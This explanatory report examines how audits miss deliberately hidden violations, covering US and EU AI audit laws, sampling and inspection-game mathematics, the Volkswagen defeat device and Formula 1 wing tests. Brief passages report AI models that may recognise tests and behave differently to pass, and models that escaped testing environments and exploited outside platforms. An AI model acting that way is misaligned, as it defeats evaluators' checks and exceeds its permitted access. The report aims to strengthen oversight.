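# Detecting hidden non-compliance under AI audits and official oversight

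## What an audit checks, and how a violation can stay hidden

Governments, sports bodies and investors use tests and audits to check whether the people they oversee follow the rules. A test can give a correct result and still mislead the public if the testers use the wrong conditions or examine the wrong thing. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits on a laboratory's rollers but exceeded them many times over on the road, as researchers and regulators exposed in 2015. An AI developer could give outside auditors one model, which they examine thoroughly and find safe, while the company's own staff work every day with a more capable model that the auditors don't know about.

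The *auditee* is the firm, laboratory, athlete or state whose compliance is being checked. An *overseer* is anyone with authority to check or enforce compliance, such as a regulator, an inspector, a testing laboratory or an appointed auditor. A *test* is a single trial with a set procedure and a result, such as a urine analysis or a batch of questions put to an AI model. An *audit* is a broader, independent check of an auditee's claims and practices against a standard, using evidence the public may not see. It may consist largely of reading documents and interviewing staff. A *covert practice* is conduct that breaks or undermines a rule and that the auditee deliberately hides from those who check compliance. A *frontier AI developer* is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that builds AI models among the most capable of their time.

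### Error, negligence and concealment

A developer that is legally required to report serious incidents to the state may fail to do so for different reasons. An engineer may misread a log and record a break-in by an AI system as a harmless glitch, which is an honest error. The company may never have assigned anyone to read the logs, which is negligence, since a careful company would have. Or a manager may understand exactly what happened and keep it out of the incident file. The state can't distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives no report. An auditor who visits can find the engineer's log or the gap in the company's procedures, but the manager has had time to anticipate what an auditor will ask to see and may have hidden the evidence.

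Most audits are good at finding mistakes and negligence but bad at finding violations that someone has deliberately hidden. An auditor usually starts from records that the auditee supplies and draws a sample from them. If 5% of the records contain an error, a random sample of 60 will include at least one bad record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). But a practice that left no entry in the records won't appear in a sample of any size. Accountants have long accepted that an audit of company accounts is more likely to miss fraud than error, because the people behind a fraud work to hide it. Treating every document as a possible forgery would take far more time and require more intrusive powers, even though most auditees have forged nothing.

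The new state laws on AI audits follow this pattern. California's two statutes on AI auditors define the audits they cover as assessments of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law (Mondaq, 2026). Internal controls are a company's own procedures for following the rules. They catch mistakes by junior staff, but senior people who want to conceal something can often switch them off. In Illinois, the auditor's report must explain each deviation from the law and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). This format suits a client who wants to improve. Auditors can aim higher. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale proposed in January 2026, grade audits of frontier developers by how much confidence they support.

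### Three routes to concealment

A covert practice can survive an audit when the conditions during the test differ from normal operation. The auditee must either know when the test is happening or build a product that can detect it. A factory that runs its filters only on the day of an announced inspection relies on the first method, and the diesel cars relied on the second. In both cases the overseer's measurements are accurate for the test but don't describe normal operation. AI adds a complication. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators worry models may recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

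A covert practice can also fall below what the test can detect, or outside its scope. The *sensitivity* of a test is the probability that it flags a violation that is present in what it examines. An athlete who takes a very small dose of a banned substance may leave too little in the blood for the laboratory to find. Even a highly sensitive test can't detect a violation in a sample that nobody took. The *detection probability*, the overall chance that an overseer finds a violation, therefore depends on both sensitivity and scope. If auditors examine half of a company's models with a test of 90% sensitivity, and the violation is equally likely to be in any of them, they have a 45% chance of finding it. That chance drops to zero if the violation is in a model that the company never declared and the auditors therefore don't examine.

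A short deadline can also limit what an audit checks. According to a disclosure by SecureBio, cited by NPR, the nonprofit, which evaluates what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess the model Astra before its public release, but received four. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and could not have found a problem in the part it left out, though nothing here suggests that OpenAI had anything to hide.

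The remaining way a violation can stay hidden is that the overseer has a reason not to expose it. An inspector may take a bribe, a national laboratory may answer to the same ministry that wants its athletes to win, or an auditor may hope for next year's contract. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, who told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Such pressure is much milder than a bribe, but it is harder to prove, and it can work without anyone lying if an auditor decides not to press certain questions.

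Different ways of hiding a violation need different remedies. A more sensitive test does not help if the inspector has been bribed, and even an honest inspector cannot examine a model she does not know exists.

### What a frontier AI developer could hide

An outside check could miss several practices that affect safety. These are possibilities based on how AI companies build and use models, not accusations against any company.

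**Undeclared training runs and internal deployments.** A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff or automated systems use a model that the public may never see. A model can do damage without being sold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries cover only the assessments that a company chose to make, so if it leaves out a model altogether, nothing in the summary will reveal the omission.

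**Safeguards removed after review.** Suppose an auditor checks a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons, and finds that it works. A month later the developer loosens the filter because customers complain that it blocks legitimate questions. The audit report still accurately describes the version the auditor saw. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and often nobody else will know about the change.

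**Selective test results.** A developer can give a false picture without falsifying anything. If a model behaves dangerously in 20% of trials, it has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of showing no dangerous behaviour in a ten-trial safety test. A developer that runs the whole test ten times, with small changes to the set-up, has about a two in three chance of getting at least one such result, and it can publish only that one. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many times the developer ran the test. Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, but NPR found that these cards can give little detail about how the developers reached their results.

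**Unreported incidents.** If a model harms another company, that company can go public, but the developer may be the only witness to harm that stays inside its own computers. The wording of reporting duties can also let a developer avoid reporting. In Illinois, a developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A developer that deliberately avoids investigating may never learn enough to trigger this duty, and an outsider would struggle to tell this from ordinary negligence.

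### What the law requires as of December 2026

Three American states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Levi and colleagues note that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to identify large developers. The laws focus on extreme risks. California and Illinois define a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

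California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework (their written protocols for managing catastrophic risk). They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check compliance. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims, which is weaker than requiring those bodies to do so. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting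 point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A published commitment also gives prosecutors a standard to enforce, provided that someone discovers the company violated it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. It does not require an outside audit either. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* recounts that advocates had pushed for an audit requirement, but neither state's final law kept one.

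Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Sources differ on what the auditor must examine. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, whereas DLA Piper (2026), quoting part of the statute, limits it to the section on frontier AI frameworks. If the narrower reading is correct, an auditor might never check whether the developer reported its incidents. Illinois also does not license or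 register auditors, as James and Chase Malackowski point out in an opinion piece in The Korea Times. They run an AI assurance company and stand to gain from a formal profession, but their description of the law does not depend on that interest.

California has done the reverse, regulating auditors without requiring audits. AB 1405 bars unregistered persons from selling or conducting covered AI audits from 2029, and it forbids auditors to take on work where a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the "independent verification organization", for auditors whose expertise the state has recognised. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both in September 2026 and then ordered state agencies to bring parts of the work forward to 2027. SB 813 explicitly rules out any duty for developers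 to hire an auditor, according to the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). As an incentive, it makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and impose fines, but it does not have to examine every model. NPR reports that the Act recommends but does not require that large developers bring in outside evaluators.

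The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory that never appointed an auditor would break its pledge without breaking the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal documents, but only after the harm has occurred. In the same week, Newsom published recommendations that would make independent testing mandatory, but Wiblin stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of them is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of the state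 laws.

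## How inspection rates, test sensitivity and penalties decide whether cheating pays

Whether an auditee gains on average from secretly breaking a rule depends on how often the overseer inspects, how sensitive the test is and how heavy the penalty is. Much of the theory comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The same calculations apply to inspections of log files or computer chips at an AI developer.

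### How much a random sample can find

Suppose a developer holds 200 log files, four of which record a violation, and an inspector opens 20 at random. The first bad file stays unopened with probability 180/200. If it does, the second stays unopened with probability 179/199, because 179 of the other 199 files are left unopened. The corresponding probabilities for the third and fourth are 178/198 and 177/197. Multiplying the four fractions gives a probability of 0.65 that she opens none of the bad files, so she has about a 35% chance of finding at least one violation, provided she recognises every violation she opens.

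For N items, D violations and a sample of n, the chance of missing every violation is

(1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1)).

Each factor is slightly smaller than the one before it, so the product can't exceed (1 − n/N)^D. An inspector who accepts a probability β of missing everything can set this simpler expression equal to β and solve for the sample size:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)).

IAEA inspectors use this approximation. For the 200 files, a 95% chance of detection means β = 0.05, and the formula gives a sample of 105.4, which an inspector would round up to 106. That is more than five times the original 20. The formula is cautious, since the exact calculation shows that 105 is enough. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method never saves more than three samples in any case that matters for safeguards.

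An inspector doesn't know D in advance, so safeguards experts work it out from the harm they want to prevent. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount that might be enough for a bomb. If each fuel assembly in a storage pond holds 2 kilograms, a state would have to empty at least four of them, so D is 4. The state could also take a little from many assemblies, but that makes D larger and a random sample more likely to include one of them.

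*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies this reasoning to AI chips, proposing that chips keep occasional records of the models they train and that inspectors check a random sample of chips. A training run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold in the three American state laws, would occupy a large share of a company's hardware. If the company owned 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 400 times smaller, would take about 24,300 inspections a year. These figures assume that the inspectors have a complete list of the company's chips.

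Sampling works much less well against a violation that leaves a single trace. If a manager has altered one incident report, D is 1 and the formula becomes n = N(1 − β). The inspector must open 95% of the files for a 95% chance of finding the altered one. For a suspected violation of this kind, a tip about where to look will help an overseer more than a larger random sample.

### Why repeating a test can add nothing

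If the test has a sensitivity of only 60%, each bad file has a 10% chance of being in the sample of 20 and, if sampled, a 60% chance of being detected, or 6% overall. The chance of detecting at least one of the four bad files falls to about 22% (1 − 0.94⁴). To get back to 95%, the inspector would have to open about 176 files.

This calculation assumes that the test has an independent 60% chance of detecting each bad file. But a test may always detect some methods of concealment and never detect others. Suppose that it detects 60% of methods, and that the auditee used the same method for all four files. A sample of 20 then gives a 21% chance of detection, almost the same as before. But an inspector who opens all 200 files has only a 60% chance, not the 97% calculated by assuming independence. The error is therefore small for small samples, but serious when an overseer claims high confidence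 because the sample was large.

How much repeated audits improve detection depends on how independent they are. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year and recognises 80% of the deficiencies in what he checks. He has a 32% chance of catching a particular deficient control in one audit. Over three annual audits, the chance rises to 69% (1 − 0.68³) if each audit is an independent attempt. If he picks the controls afresh each year but his procedure always misses the same one deficiency in five, the chance is 63% after three audits and can never exceed 80%. If he also checks the same eight controls every year, it stays at 32% however many audits he does.

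*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a higher detection rate or better-chosen samples would help more than extra auditors. Its formula doesn't quite establish this, since doubling the number of controls checked has the same effect as doubling the sensitivity. The argument depends instead on automated checks, which can raise sensitivity at low cost. A stronger reason is that extra auditors who use the same procedure will miss the same things.

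Checks on spent-fuel ponds show how much test sensitivity can matter. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compares three instruments for checking used fuel under water. The fastest takes an experienced inspector about three seconds per assembly, but in the paper's model it detects a theft only if every fuel pin in the assembly is gone. An inspector could use it to check a pond of 2,500 assemblies in about two hours, and could repeat the check every day without ever detecting a theft of only some of an assembly's pins. The slowest instrument takes seven minutes per assembly and can detect a single missing pin. In the model, a 90% chance of detection, however the thief spread the removals, required a mixture of all three instruments and about 53 hours of measurement. That calculation leaves out the possibility that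 someone might replace the pins with convincing dummies.

Safeguards statisticians avoid treating repeated readings from one instrument as independent chances to detect a loss. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, assumes the worse case, in which measurement errors are systematic and an instrument errs in the same way each time. When a loss is too small for the first instrument to detect, their method uses a more accurate instrument on a smaller sample rather than relying on a second reading from the first. Two AI evaluators who put the same questions to a model in the same way likewise add little to each other's findings, even if they work for different organisations.

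### Why most alarms can be false

A test also has a *false-positive rate*, the probability that it flags an auditee who has complied. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 firms are violating a rule, and that a test has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 firms that comply, so only 90 of the 585 flagged firms, about 15%, are violating the rule.

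The test is still useful. Only ten of the 9,415 firms it clears are violators, so a clean result cuts the probability of a violation from 1% to about 0.1%. A flag raises it to 15%, which justifies a closer look but not a fine. A second test of the flagged firms, with the same error rates, would raise the share of true flags to about 77% but also clear nine more violators. As with missed violations, this works only if the errors are independent. A harmless feature of a firm's records that set off the first test may well set off the second.

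The share of flags that are correct also depends on which firms the overseer tests. If she uses insiders' tips to choose a group in which 20% of firms are violators, about 82% of the same test's flags will be correct.

Larger samples bring more false alarms as well as more detections. If the test has a 5% false-positive rate per file, an honest developer has a 64% chance of at least one false flag when an inspector opens 20 files, and should expect about five when the inspector opens 105. Someone has to investigate each flag, and an overseer without the staff to do so may start to ignore flags or make the test less sensitive.

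### When a violation stops paying

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) restates his argument and applies it to training AI models.

Let g be the gain from a violation that goes undetected, F the penalty if the overseer detects it, and p the detection probability. An offender who loses the gain when caught can expect (1 − p)g − pF on average. This is negative, and the violation doesn't pay, when

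p > g/(g + F).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same threshold for a state that is considering whether to break an arms-control treaty. If the overseer inspects with probability q and the test has sensitivity s, the detection probability is q × s. The inspection rate must therefore satisfy

q > g/(s(g + F)).

If a violation brings a gain of 10 when undetected and a penalty of 90 when detected, the detection probability must exceed 10% to deter it. With a perfect test, the overseer has to inspect more than 10% of the time. That threshold rises to 20% at a sensitivity of 0.5 and to 50% at 0.2. At 0.1, the violation breaks even under constant inspection, and below 0.1 no inspection rate is enough. The overseer then needs a better test or a heavier penalty. A penalty of 190 would halve the required detection probability to 5%.

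A test can therefore deter violations even if it gives the public little assurance. The inspector who opens 20 log files using a test with 60% sensitivity has a 22% chance of finding a violation, so a clean report from her is weak evidence that the developer has complied. But if the penalty is nine times the gain, that chance is more than twice what is needed to make the violation unprofitable.

The condition becomes stricter if the offender keeps the gain even when caught, as a company may when a regulator fines it without recovering its profits. The violation then stops paying only when p exceeds g/F, and if the penalty is smaller than the gain, the violation pays even when detection is certain. In Illinois, where the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, a developer that saved more than that by skipping an audit would still profit, unless it also stood to lose customers or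 face other legal action.

Becker's condition also depends on the offender's estimate of the detection probability, which may be wrong. An auditee that doesn't know how good a test is may comply needlessly or take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. And many violations are a matter of degree. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of machine unlearning, the removal of particular data's influence from a trained model. The company decides how thoroughly to remove that influence, and the auditor decides how intensively to check. In a model like this, a stricter audit may lead the company to remove the influence more thoroughly but still not comply fully.

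### The inspection game

Becker's condition takes the inspection rate as given, but an inspector adjusts it to what she expects the auditee to do. Inspections cost money, and if everybody complied she would prefer to spend it elsewhere. Game theorists have studied this situation since the arms-control negotiations of the 1960s. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey applications that also include accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, point out that an inspection game differs from factory quality control because the auditee, unlike a faulty product, acts strategically.

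Suppose the gain from a violation is 10, the penalty is 90 and the test has sensitivity 0.5. An inspection costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 20 to her because it prevents further harm. If she always inspected, the auditee would comply and she would be wasting money. If she never inspected, the auditee would violate and she would want to start inspecting. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, both sides choose at random.

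The inspector must inspect at the rate that leaves the auditee indifferent between complying and violating, which is the 20% from Becker's condition. At any other rate, the auditee would always choose the better option and the inspector would adjust. The auditee's violation rate, v, must also leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection brings her v × 0.5 × 20 on average and costs 1, so v is 10%.

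If the legislature raises the penalty from 90 to 190, the auditee will be indifferent between complying and violating at a lower inspection rate. But the inspector's costs and benefits haven't changed, so the violation rate that leaves her indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting is still 10%.

| | Penalty of 90 | Penalty of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 10% | 10% |
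| Share of violations that the inspector catches | 10% | 5% |
| Caught violations, as a share of all cases | 1% | 0.5% |

The heavier penalty has halved the number of inspections and left the number of violations unchanged. Someone who saw only the enforcement statistics would see half as many violations caught and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

A better test does reduce violations in this model. If sensitivity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the violation rate falls from 10% to about 6%, and cheaper inspections have a similar effect. Fewer false alarms also reduce violations. Avenhaus analyses a version in which the only drawback of inspecting, for the inspector, is the trouble that false alarms cause. The violation rate then depends on the test's error rates and the inspector's payoffs, and again not on the penalty. If the inspector gains as much from catching a violation as she loses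 from a false alarm, and sensitivity is 90%, cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% lowers the violation rate from 10% to about 5%.

The result about penalties assumes that both sides know each other's payoffs and calculate accurately, that the auditee has no moral objection to cheating, and that the inspector is free to inspect less when she expects fewer violations. The last assumption fits the European Commission, whose examinations are optional, better than it fits the annual auditor in Illinois.

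The inspector must also gain nothing from the penalty. Avenhaus models a case where the inspector does gain, ticket inspection on public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. In equilibrium, the inspection rate equals the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare-dodging equals the cost of an inspection divided by the fine. If the fare is 3, the fine 60 and an inspection costs 1.50, inspectors check 5% of passengers and 2.5% travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both figures, because the transport company keeps the money and each caught passenger is worth more to it. The real inspection rate in Munich was close to the model's prediction, but the model also predicted that fines would cover the cost of inspections, and they didn't. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers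 recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

Behaviour may also not settle into the equilibrium at all. Agarwal and colleagues set up a similar game between two AI models, one that answers programming questions and another that decides whether to flag the answers. They showed that the models' behaviour wouldn't generally settle into the equilibrium as training continued. They therefore let a third program keep adjusting both models' rewards, and report that this cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. The result concerns software in training and isn't evidence of how companies respond to regulators, but it illustrates that an overseer who can revise the rules doesn't have to accept the equilibrium of a fixed game.

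### Announcing the inspection rate in advance

An inspector can avoid the problem by committing to an inspection rate before the auditee chooses whether to comply. Suppose the penalty is the original 90, and the auditee believes her when she announces a rate of 21%. The detection probability is then 10.5%, and a violation would bring the auditee an average loss of 0.5, so it complies. Committing to inspect one percentage point more often than in the equilibrium without commitment reduces violations from 10% to zero.

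Michael Maschler made this observation in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a general version. The committed inspector can use the same rate as before, or a slightly higher one, and does better, while the auditee does no worse. A heavier penalty is also useful again, because it lets a committed inspector save money by inspecting less. With a penalty of 190, a rate just over 10% can deter violations.

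The promise is hard to keep. Once every auditee complies, inspections find nothing, and the inspector's budget office will ask why she still pays for them. If she quietly cuts back and the auditees find out, violations return. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that triggers inspections with a probability others can verify. A statutory minimum can serve the same purpose. India's data-protection rules and the Illinois AI law both require a yearly audit, which sets q at 100%. Deterrence then depends on the audit's sensitivity, which a fixed date may lower by giving the auditee time to prepare.

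A limited number of inspections is a further problem if the auditee can count them. In von Stengel's model, the auditee complies while the inspector has inspections left and violates once she has used them up, so she should avoid using them early. If she has one inspection in twelve months and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, her best plan is to choose the month at random, with probability 1/13 for each of the first eleven months and 2/13 for the last. She can follow this plan without knowing whether she has already missed a violation, which she usually won't know.

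Committing to an inspection rate doesn't ensure that the auditor has a good test. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors decide whether to pay for better methods, and AI companies see the audit's quality before deciding how safe to be. If the government pays auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, the companies behave well whenever a good auditor is present. The good auditor then catches nobody, earns nothing and stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. propose that the government instead pay every auditor and reclaim the money from those later found to have missed unsafe behaviour. In their simulations, this sustained good auditing in much of the range where society needed it, though it slowed some companies unnecessarily when the risks were low. The government would also have to watch for incidents itself, because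 it can reclaim a payment only if it learns of a violation that the auditor missed.

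## When the product behaves differently under test

A regulator that tests hundreds of products needs a procedure that gives the same result in any laboratory. Manufacturers want to know that procedure before they design anything, and they want to be sure that their competitors face the same one. Regulators therefore fix the test conditions and publish them, but manufacturers then also know which conditions nobody will check.

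Some manufacturers design for the tested conditions. If the laboratory is always between 20 and 30°C, an exhaust system that hardly works in winter will still pass. Such a product does nothing special during the test, and would perform just as well for a customer who used it in the same way. Other manufacturers make the product detect the test, using a cue that is always present in the laboratory and rare outside it. A *defeat device* is a design feature that makes a product comply under test conditions but not in normal use. Designing around a gap in the test is often legal, while using a defeat device usually isn't. But in either case, an outsider sees a product that does worse in use than in the laboratory. Volkswagen exploited that ambiguity for almost eighteen months after researchers had measured its cars on the road.

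### What Volkswagen's cars had to pass

A carmaker can't sell a model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). California issues its own through the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The pollutant at issue was nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. The limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the most important emissions test. With the car's driven wheels on rollers, a driver follows a prescribed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The test lasts 31 minutes and covers about 18 kilometres, and the speed never exceeds 91 km/h. Supplementary cycles cover harder acceleration and the use of air conditioning. All of these tests are run on rollers, and their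 speed patterns are public.

The manufacturer must also describe and justify every design feature that adjusts the emission controls in response to sensed conditions, such as speed or temperature. Some of these features are legitimate, since an engine may need to weaken its controls briefly to avoid damage. Under American law, such a feature is a defeat device if it weakens the controls in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, unless an exception applies, such as for starting the engine or preventing an accident.

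Volkswagen admitted cheating on US emissions tests in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice as part of its guilty plea. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel for the American market, and their supervisors realised that they couldn't meet the stricter limits due in 2007 with a car that enough people would want to buy. The engineers wrote software that recognised the speed patterns of the official tests, ran the emission controls fully during a test, and cut them back on the road, where NOx sometimes rose to 35 times the limit. Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 a supervisor told a meeting to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

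Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with a larger 3.0-litre engine. Its cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution, and the software injected less of it outside tests. A car that used less needed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and could go longer between services.

### Three diesels on Californian roads

The researchers who exposed the software weren't looking for it. European scientists had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the permitted NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels did under the stricter American limits. The project was small, with a proposed budget of about $194,000 and an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

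The team tested three cars. Cars A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A removed NOx by trapping it in a catalyst and B by injecting urea. Car C was larger, with a 3.0-litre engine and urea injection. The team rented two of the cars, got the third from a private owner, and checked all three for fault codes. The report didn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

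The researchers loaded each car with portable instruments and gas bottles and drove it on set routes: a motorway and city streets in Los Angeles, a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres, and city streets in San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. CARB tested cars A and B on rollers in its own laboratory.

| NOx in grams per kilometre (limit 0.043) | Car A | Car B | Car C |
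|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, official city cycle | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Los Angeles motorway | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mountain road | 1.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| San Diego city streets | 1.48 | 0.68 | not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | not tested | 0.82 | 0.05 |

On the road, car A exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and car B by a factor of 5 to 20, yet both passed comfortably in the laboratory. The contrast is especially hard to explain on the Los Angeles city route, because officials had derived the laboratory cycle from essentially the same route. Car A emitted 45 times as much NOx there as in the laboratory, and car B about 50 times as much. The road tests also began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, since emission controls work worst when cold. Car C showed that a diesel could stay near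 the limit in ordinary driving, though it too emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road.

Thompson and colleagues suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. The second guess was close to what Audi had done with its larger engine. The researchers didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed that the laboratory test didn't predict emissions on the road, but not whether the difference was deliberate.

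### How regulators obtained an admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to deal with the regulators' questions. According to the statement of facts, supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. A presentation that April set out the possible fines per car. In October, employees gave CARB false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. The company also offered repairs. It presented a software update as an improvement, but the update helped the cars recognise a test more reliably by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

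CARB kept asking more specific questions and ran further tests of its own. The regulators finally gained leverage by threatening to withhold the annual certificate for the 2016 models, which meant Volkswagen could no longer gain by delay. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting on 19 August 2015 that would have continued the concealment, but an employee ignored it and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers and on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation on 18 September.

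In late August, Volkswagen's lawyers prepared an order to preserve documents, which its German headquarters issued on 1 September. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of files, though the company later recovered many of them.

EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports about 590,000 affected cars, a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil payments of $1.5 billion. A separate settlement for the 2.0-litre cars came to $14.7 billion (EPA, 2017). These sums total about $32,000 per car, excluding the settlement for the larger engines. The court also put the company on probation for three years under an independent monitor. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* records that IAV, an engineering firm that helped write the software, agreed to pay $35 million.

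### Why certification missed it for years

The EPA's inspection rate was close to the maximum, because every model needed a new certificate every year. But the test had almost no chance of detecting this violation, so neither frequent testing nor a heavy penalty could do much to deter it.

Later checks had the same weakness. American regulators tested used cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but also on rollers. Heavy lorries had to meet emission limits on the road, but cars did not. The requirement to disclose any feature that adjusted the emission controls didn't help either, because it relied on the manufacturer to describe its own defeat device.

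Carmakers in Europe had also been selling diesels that met the letter of the rules but polluted far more on the road. ICCT (2015) treats Volkswagen's software as a move from exploiting loopholes to breaking the law, but attributes both practices to the same weak testing. When a whole industry's products do worse outside the laboratory, a regulator can't tell from high emissions alone which manufacturer has cheated.

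### When the rule and the test disagree: Formula 1

Formula 1 racing teams openly try to get as much as possible out of the wording of the rules, and they disagree about when this becomes cheating. The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA) writes the rules and inspects the cars.

Wings are the longest-running example. A wing presses the car onto the track in corners but slows it on the straights, so a wing that bends out of the way at high speed can provide grip in corners while slowing the car less on the straights. The rules require bodywork to be rigidly fixed. Since nothing is perfectly rigid, inspectors apply a set load to a stationary car and measure how far the wing moves. A designer can arrange the layers of carbon fibre so that a wing is stiff under the test load and more flexible under the forces of a race. Teams whose wings pass argue that the test is the only workable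 definition of "rigid". Their rivals answer that the general rule also applies on the track, and that passing the test is only evidence of compliance.

The FIA has reserved the right to add tests for any part it suspects of moving, and has used that right mid-season. It introduced stricter rear-wing tests in June 2021, after video from the cars showed wings tilting backwards at speed. It cut the permitted movement of the front wing under a standard load from 15 to 10 millimetres, starting with the Spanish Grand Prix in June 2025. Some observers had expected this to hurt McLaren, the leading team, but its cars finished first and second in that race. Either flexible wings had mattered less than people thought, or the teams had adapted in time.

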